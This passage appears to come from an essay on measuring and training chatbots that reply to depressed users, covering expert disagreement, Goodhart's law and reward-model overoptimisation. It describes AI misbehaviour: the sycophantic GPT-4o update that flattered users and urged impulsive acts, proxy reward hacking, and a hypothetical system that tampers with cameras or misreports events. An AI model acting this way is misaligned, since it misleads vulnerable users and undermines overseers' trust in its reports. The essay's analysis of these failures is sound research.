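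These correlations also use each model's average over 1,000 conversations, which hides mistakes in rating individual replies. If a judge rated half of one model's replies a point too high and the other half a point too low, that model's average would be exactly right. So a company could rely on the judges' ratings of guidance to choose between chatbots, but to train one reply by reply it would need evidence like that from VERA-MH, which compared judges and clinicians on each conversation.

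### Can averaging recover the right answer?

When experts disagree, developers usually average their ratings. Ratings of 3, 3 and 3 have the same average as ratings of 5, 3 and 1, so a chatbot trained on averages can't learn the difference. Jafari and colleagues argue that such averages are arithmetic compromises that may not reflect any expert's judgement.

If the experts' disagreement is random error, it makes sense to discard it by averaging their ratings, as surveyors do with several measurements of the same field. Suppose a chatbot's reply deserves a 3, and each expert's rating misses by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The average of three ratings then has a standard deviation of 0.58, and the average of 25 has a standard deviation of 0.2. Ratings of 5, 3 and 1 would be an unlucky draw, and with enough experts the average would settle near 3.

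Averaging more ratings makes a label more stable even if there is no right answer to recover. If the intraclass correlation for one rater is $\rho$, the reliability of an average of $k$ raters is

$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

For boundaries, $\rho$ is 0.087, so an average of three psychiatrists has a reliability of about 0.22. With 95 psychiatrists it would be 0.90, which means a second group of 95, recruited in the same way, would produce much the same averages. If half of all psychiatrists thought like A and half like C, both groups would give the reply to the woman with the baby an average of about 3. On the rubric, a 3 is for a reply with a partial disclaimer that is still a little too directive, but neither A nor C thought that of this reply. If the researchers recruited more psychiatrists like C, the average would move toward 2 even though the reply had not changed.

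It is less clear how much of the disagreement among Jafari and colleagues' three psychiatrists was of this kind. The researchers interviewed the psychiatrists afterwards and concluded that each had a coherent clinical philosophy: A put safety first, B cared most about whether users would go on to seek help, and C emphasized cultural context. The results for boundaries support this, because C's explanation fits C's ratings very well. But with only one psychiatrist for each philosophy, we can't tell whether their differences reflect schools of practice or personal habits. No psychiatrist rated the same reply twice, so we also don't know how often each would have given a different rating the second time.

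Part of the argument seems to rest on a mistake. Jafari and colleagues say that C considered the replies more harmful than the other raters did, and treat this as part of a consistently strict outlook. C gave the highest scores on both harm scales, about 4.7 and 4.8, but a 5 on the published rubric means no foreseeable harm. C therefore apparently considered the replies safer than the other raters did.

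Some raters differ in how generous they are, rather than through random error or disagreement over principle. On average, A's ratings were about half a point higher than C's across all eight scales. If one psychiatrist is simply more generous, a developer can subtract the difference, as Lin did with language models. Subtraction wouldn't help with boundaries, because C gave nearly every reply the same score, which showed almost nothing about which replies were better.

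Averaging can also be a bad idea when there is a right answer. On the rubric's scale for severity of harm, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, a 3 means limited or reversible harm, and a 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely. Suppose a developer scores the harm of these outcomes as 0, 10 and 1,000. If all three experts give a reply a 3, its expected harm is 10. If they give another reply a 5, a 3 and a 1, and each rating is equally likely to be right, its expected harm is about 337. The second reply is far more worrying, though both average 3. So a developer who believes each reply has a true level of danger also has a reason to keep the individual ratings.

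### Alternatives to a single average

A developer can keep the whole distribution of ratings and train a model to predict what share of experts would give each one. The chatbot could then be more cautious, or pass the conversation to a person, when a reply is likely to divide experts. Jafari and colleagues recommend this use of disagreement, and note that researchers who study search engines already use predicted disagreement to decide which documents need another review. But three raters are too few to do this well. If 20% of psychiatrists would consider a reply dangerous, there is a 51% chance that none of the three raters would.

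A developer could also model each school of practice separately. Experts would state their approach before rating, and the developer would train a model to predict how each school would rate a reply. It might predict that psychiatrists like A would give the reply to the woman with the baby a 4 and those like C would give it a 2. Methods that give more weight to raters who agree with the majority, such as Dawid and Skene's, would instead treat the smaller school as inaccurate.

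Someone would still have to choose between the ratings of 4 and 2. A crisis line could choose the school of thought that suits its callers. The choice is harder for a general-purpose chatbot, which often can't tell whether a user is idly curious about coping with stress or in immediate danger. The developer also has to decide which groups' ratings to count. Jafari and colleagues point out that patients, carers and community health workers may have different ideas about what makes a good reply, and that asking only psychiatrists gives them authority without showing that they are right.

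A developer can state a policy openly and use experts or automated judges only to check whether replies follow it. VERA-MH comes close to this, since anyone can read its rubric and object to it. Independent researchers can also base a test on published standards. Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* (2026) describes a test of OpenAI's health chatbot by researchers at Mount Sinai in New York, who used guidelines from 56 medical societies to determine how urgently each invented patient needed care. The chatbot showed crisis alerts inconsistently when users described specific plans to harm themselves. Anyone who disputes that result can challenge a particular guideline instead of an average of unnamed experts' opinions.

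An open policy can still be a bad one, and a chatbot may learn to follow its wording without helping anyone. Clinicians' agreement about whether replies follow the policy does not rule out either problem. For example, a rule that chatbots must always say they are not professionals might keep some users from relying on them too much, but it might also drive away people who have nobody else to talk to. A trial could measure how often each happens by giving the reminder to some users but not others. The developer would still have to decide how many people it is acceptable to drive away to protect the rest.

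## What optimisation does to an imprecise target

Two measures of depression can agree about almost every patient in a clinic but disagree once someone optimises for one of them. A drug company may recruit the patients who score highest, a doctor may treat whichever symptoms will bring the total down, and a developer may train a chatbot until its ratings stop rising. They all end up with cases unlike those on which the measures agreed.

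### Choosing people by their scores

Suppose questionnaire totals and clinicians' severity ratings both follow bell curves, are jointly normal, and correlate at 0.8. A drug company wants severely ill patients, so it picks people whose questionnaire totals are 3 standard deviations above average. On the clinicians' ratings, these people will average

$$0.8 \times 3 = 2.4$$

standard deviations above the mean. Individual ratings scatter around 2.4 with a standard deviation of 0.6, so only about 16% of the recruits are as extreme on the clinicians' ratings as on the questionnaire. If the measures correlated at only 0.5, as many depression scales do, the recruits would average 1.5.

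If the company had picked people by clinicians' ratings instead, they would have averaged 2.4 on the questionnaire, so the gap doesn't show that the questionnaire is the worse measure. The gap is error if one measure is the true severity and the other is a noisy reading of it, but if both are admissible definitions of severity, it only shows how much the definitions differ.

With bell curves, people who score higher on one measure are always more ill on average by the other. This may not hold if extreme scores have unusual causes. Suppose one person in 1,000 misreads the PHQ-9 and answers 3 to everything, for a total of 27, while only one in 10,000 of the others scores 27. The misreaders barely affect the correlation between the questionnaire and the clinicians' ratings, but they make up about ten of every 11 people with the top score.

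### Treating some symptoms and not others

A patient with a PHQ-9 total of 14 starts taking a drug that makes people sleepy and improves their appetite. A month later the total is 8:

| Item | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Low mood | 2 | 2 |
| Loss of interest | 2 | 2 |
| Worthlessness | 2 | 2 |
| Poor sleep | 3 | 1 |
| Fatigue | 3 | 1 |
| Appetite | 2 | 0 |
| The other three items | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 8 |

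In one sense the depression has clearly improved. Some answers are better and none is worse, so severity has fallen whatever positive weights the items are given. The size of the improvement is less clear, because it is 43% if all items count equally but 23% if low mood, loss of interest and worthlessness count triple. The patient has also gone from six symptoms on more than half the days to three, which is too few for a diagnosis even under a four-symptom rule.

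Yet the patient is as sad as before and still takes no interest in anything. If depression is an underlying pathology and the drug acted directly on sleep and appetite, the pathology hasn't changed. On the network theory, part of the depression has gone, and mood may improve later. In untreated patients these views rarely lead to different conclusions, because sleep and mood tend to improve together, but here the drug has improved sleep without improving mood. Measuring again after another month would show whether mood had improved too.

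Suppose a health service pays clinics for each point by which patients' PHQ-9 totals fall. Suppose also that a drug that helps patients sleep takes six points off in a month, while therapy takes one point each off low mood and loss of interest in three months. A clinic that wants to maximise its payment will prescribe the drug. After a year, its records will contain many patients who are well rested but still miserable, and the old correlation between totals and mood will no longer hold for them.

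### Training against predicted ratings

Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Chatbot developers face this problem when they train against a reward model's predictions of human ratings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the severity of this problem. Human ratings were too expensive for so many measurements, so a large "gold" reward model replaced the human raters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller proxy models. They then optimized a chatbot against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

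One way to optimize is best-of-$n$ sampling: the chatbot writes $n$ replies and the proxy picks its favorite. The other is reinforcement learning, which changes the chatbot itself. Gao and colleagues measured how far either method had moved the chatbot's replies from where they started with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every reply the same probability. If $d$ is its square root, the gold score under best-of-$n$ closely followed

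$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ reflects how much optimization helps at first and $\beta$ how quickly it begins to hurt. With illustrative values of 1 and 0.25, the gold score rises by 0.83 when the proxy picks from ten replies and by 1.00 when it picks from 150. It then slips back, to 0.95 with 1,000 replies and 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to 1,000 replies, and it went on to predict the results at 60,000.

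If the proxies' errors had been only independent, bell-shaped noise, the gold score would have kept rising, as in the drug company example. Gao and colleagues blame the fall mainly on replies unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

Larger proxies and more data both reduced the damage. But proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and a small panel of clinicians could easily produce fewer than that.

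Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a chatbot directly on preferences, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold model. The formula Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fitted those results too.

More recent work asks how much optimization a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an answer from a simple model in which the quality of replies follows a bell curve. The best of $N$ random replies is then roughly $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above average, which grows very slowly. People who compare $M$ pairs of replies have judged at most $2M$ of them, and their choices are no guide to the rest. Limiting the KL divergence to $K$ also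 limits how strongly a chatbot can favor the best replies. The largest possible gain is therefore roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

If this is right, increasing the data a thousandfold, from 1,000 comparisons to a million, raises the largest possible gain by only 41%. Letting $K$ grow much beyond $\log M$ adds risk without benefit.

Aouad and colleagues tested the part about data with a far larger gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the results support sharply diminishing returns more strongly than they support the exact formula.

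In these experiments the gold model is correct by definition. Gao and colleagues point out that real training has a second gap, between the labels people give and what they want, which their experiments don't capture. For replies to depressed users there may be several gold standards, since psychiatrists disagree about what makes a reply good. If a chatbot learns from psychiatrists who value disclaimers, its ratings from psychiatrists who don't care about them will probably peak sooner and fall further than its ratings from the first group.

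### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes that user feedback probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

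For example, suppose the woman with the six-week-old baby tells ChatGPT that she is exhausted but doesn't want to bother her doctor. One reply urges her to call the doctor anyway, and scores 1.0 on the primary reward and 0.2 on the extra reward, predicted thumbs. Another tells her that she is a wonderful mother who should trust her instincts, and scores 0.7 and 0.8. The first reply wins on the primary reward alone. If predicted thumbs count more than half as much as the primary reward, the second reply wins, even though nobody decided that flattering her was better than urging her to call her doctor.

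OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a weak check because it partly repeated the training. Among other things, OpenAI looked at thumbs up and thumbs down, the same kind of feedback it had just started to reward. A model that had learned to get thumbs up would do well in such a trial whether or not it helped anyone. The expert testers used a different standard, so their doubts deserved more weight than their number suggests. It would be easier to say how much more if OpenAI had reported how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well.

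This is also the company's own early assessment, and it can't separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from that of the other changes. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That is probably a better target, but someone who relies on a chatbot instead of her friends could be satisfied with it for years.

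### Wanting something that may not exist

Wentworth, who co-wrote the theorem about natural latents, argues in *The Pointers Problem* that it is hard even to say what it would mean for an AI system to pursue what people actually want, instead of ratings. He treats a person as choosing actions to maximize expected utility, $E[u(X)]$, where $X$ stands for the variables in that person's own model of the world. Most of these variables are latent. People care about trees, cars and other people's happiness, and infer all of them from what they see and hear.

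People also care about the real state of these things, not their own estimates of it. A man who wants his wife to recover from depression doesn't merely want to believe that she has recovered. Wentworth imagines an AI system that learns what someone wants by asking them to rank pictures of possible worlds. The person ranks a world low if a picture happens to show a news report about mass graves, but doesn't notice killings that the pictures leave out. The system may conclude that the person wants killings to stay out of the news.

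But if the real state is what matters, the variable has to correspond to something real. Wentworth's example of a variable with no counterpart is the happiness of ghosts. A person can want ghosts to be happy, but if there are no ghosts, nothing an AI system does could satisfy or frustrate that wish. By contrast, even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice that trees form a repeating pattern, and that it can learn about other trees by examining one. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in somebody's model.

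An AI system faces the problem whichever model it uses. If it uses the person's model, it inherits the person's mistaken predictions, while its own model may not represent the things the person cares about.

Depression seems to be an intermediate case between trees, which exist, and ghosts, which don't. Suppose the husband thinks of his wife's depression as a single illness that makes her sad and tired. If the network theory is right, there is no single illness to remove, but much of what he wants still makes sense. He wants her to enjoy things again, and she either does or doesn't. The theorem about natural latents suggests that an AI system's model is more likely to match his on whether she is clearly ill than on exactly how ill she is.

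A capable AI system will probably understand what people mean by "depression", and today's chatbots can already explain several theories of it. But understanding what the husband means doesn't make a system act on it if its training rewarded something else, such as his clicking thumbs up. Nor does it create a fact about his wife where his concept is vague. Someone who replied to Wentworth's post suggests that people have plenty of practice in finding that things they valued aren't real, and that an AI system should learn how they would want to handle such discoveries. This seems right for depression. If the husband learned that his wife's illness was a network of symptoms, he would presumably still want her doctors to treat it.

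### Questions a system may have no answer to

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), poses a related problem. It describes a hypothetical system that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that looks for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people regardless of what is really happening. The system may have the information that the cameras are wrong, and the problem is to train it to report this.

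Rewarding correct answers to questions that people can check isn't enough to ensure that a system reports what happened. A system that instead reports what a person would conclude from footage of the event will give the same answers whenever the footage is accurate. The answers differ only when the footage is misleading, which is when people most need the truth.

*ARC's first technical report* describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. For some questions, there is good reason to think such a mapping exists. Suppose a system monitors the woman with the baby through her phone, her messages and a camera in the nursery. If it predicts the data from these well, it almost certainly has information that settles whether she was asleep at three in the morning. If its answer is that she was asleep when she wasn't, it is either mistaken or misreporting.

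The question "Is her depression better?" may be different. The system could predict her sleep, her messages and her next PHQ-9 answers without representing anything that corresponds to depression. If she has changed like the patient whose total fell from 14 to 8, a complete and honest answer would be that she sleeps and eats better, that her mood hasn't changed, and that whether she has recovered depends on the definition of recovery. A system that must answer yes or no will give whichever answer its training favored, and that answer will be neither true nor a lie.

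When a system gives an unsatisfactory answer about depression, it may be withholding information, or there may be nothing more to report. Researchers could try to tell which by asking narrower questions. If the system answers consistently about sleep, work and mood but inconsistently about depression, the cause is probably the vagueness of the word "depression". That vagueness wouldn't explain an unsatisfactory answer about a clear case like Ana, who has eight symptoms.

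### What a benchmark score is evidence for

Developers often optimize for a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. In *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2025) distinguish scoring a model from measuring it, since a count of correct answers measures reasoning, for example, only if it corresponds to reasoning in a principled way. They adopt Borsboom's requirement that the attribute being measured exist and cause the scores. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) also compares medical benchmarks to psychological tests.

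Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, propose a procedure that doesn't require anyone to settle whether the attribute exists. Researchers state exactly what they want to infer from a score, list the conditions under which the inference would hold, collect evidence for and against each condition, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. A chatbot's score of 92% on a test of replies to depressed users might lead to four successively bolder inferences:

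| Inference | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| It would score about 92% on new conversations of the same kind | The test conversations are independent of the model, representative and numerous |
| It would do as well on other tests of such replies | Scores hold up with different conversations and scoring rules |
| It is good at supporting depressed people | The test covers what matters in support |
| The company should release it | Releasing at this score serves users, is fair to different groups and has no harmful wider effects |

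Optimizing for the score threatens all four. If a developer trains the model on the test conversations, or keeps adjusting it until its score rises, the model comes to depend on those conversations. Evidence that was good before may also not apply to the optimized model. If the scores of ten ordinary chatbots matched clinicians' opinions, that is some reason to trust the score of an eleventh ordinary chatbot, but much less reason to trust the score of a chatbot trained to score well. The developer needs to collect the evidence again with the optimized model.

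Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make a similar point about giving human tests to language models. A test is calibrated to one population, and its scores may mean something different in another. On one personality test with a scale from 1 to 5, average human trait scores lie between 2.89 and 3.66. A model that chose the same option every time would also score near the middle, because some questions are scored in reverse. Sühr and colleagues want researchers to check for measurement invariance, which requires that people and models with the same level of a trait have the same distribution of answers. The same check makes sense before and after optimisation, because the patient whose total fell to 8 probably has a lower mood than most people with that total.

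ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying photographs, is a reason not to be too pessimistic. Researchers competed on it for years. When others later collected new photographs in the same way, the models did 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. The drop was smaller for newer models, which suggests that overfitting to the old photographs wasn't the main cause. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet is more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how good they are. But people mostly agree about what is in a photograph, even though roughly a fifth of the ImageNet pictures could have more than one label. Psychiatrists agree much less about replies to depressed people.

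### Which remedies help

Using several measures helps if their errors differ. Suppose four measures each correlate at 0.8 with what a clinic cares about, and their errors are independent. People who score 3 standard deviations above the mean on the average of the four will typically be 2.8 above the mean on what the clinic cares about, compared with 2.4 for a single measure. If half of each measure's error variance is common to all four, the figure falls to 2.6, and adding more such measures can't raise it above 2.65. Aouad and colleagues cite a study of groups of reward models whose title reports that they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", as one would expect if the models share some errors.

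How the measures are combined matters too. In a sum, a large gain on sleep can make up for no gain on mood. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is about how systems exploit combined rewards. Instead of relying on the total alone, a clinic could count a patient as better only if both the total and the mood item improve, so the patient who went from 14 to 8 would not count. This rule suits a target with several admissible definitions, but it will overlook some real benefits, such as sleeping properly.

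Limiting optimization is a sensible precaution when the true score eventually falls. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, a follow-up to Wentworth's post, claims that an approximation of human values is almost never good enough to optimize. The reward model experiments suggest that this is too pessimistic for mild optimization, which usually improved the gold score before lowering it, but someone has to know when to stop. Gao and colleagues found that penalizing a chatbot for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping early, and didn't give a better gold score for the same distance moved.

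When random error is the only problem, optimising less gives a worse result. If the drug company chose people 2 standard deviations above the mean instead of 3, it would recruit less severely ill patients, who would average 1.6 on the clinicians' ratings instead of 2.4. Optimising less also doesn't fix a bad target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, makes this point and recommends combining limits on optimisation with improvements to the reward.

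To know when to stop, developers need a measure they aren't optimizing. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises testing the final system against human judgements held out of training. The GPT-4o update suggests that the held-out measure should also be of a different kind from the target. For the clinic paid by PHQ-9 points, an interview about mood would be a better check than a second questionnaire with the same questions about sleep.

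A held-out measure also becomes less reliable the more a developer uses it to choose between versions of a chatbot. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good versions and releases the one with the best held-out score. If the scores contain random error, the winner will on average appear better than it is by 1.9 standard deviations of that error. The developer therefore needs a different measure to judge the winner.

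Finally, people can revise the target after seeing how optimization has affected it. Gao and colleagues calculate that periodically retraining the reward model on new human ratings should reduce the harm from unfamiliar replies, but not the harm from ordinary noise. Correcting one fault at a time is less promising. In the 2024 study of direct training, correcting for length didn't stop overoptimization and may have made it worse, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that removing a single bias can shift the optimization pressure elsewhere.

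Revising a target also requires judgement that scores can't provide. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and said it would block future releases based on testers' doubts, even when trials with users look good. Users had liked the flattering model, so someone at OpenAI had to decide to treat the flattery as a fault rather than as what users want. The clinic faces a similar decision about its patients who sleep well but are miserable. It can give mood more weight or decide that those patients needed sleep most, and it would be wise to ask them before choosing.
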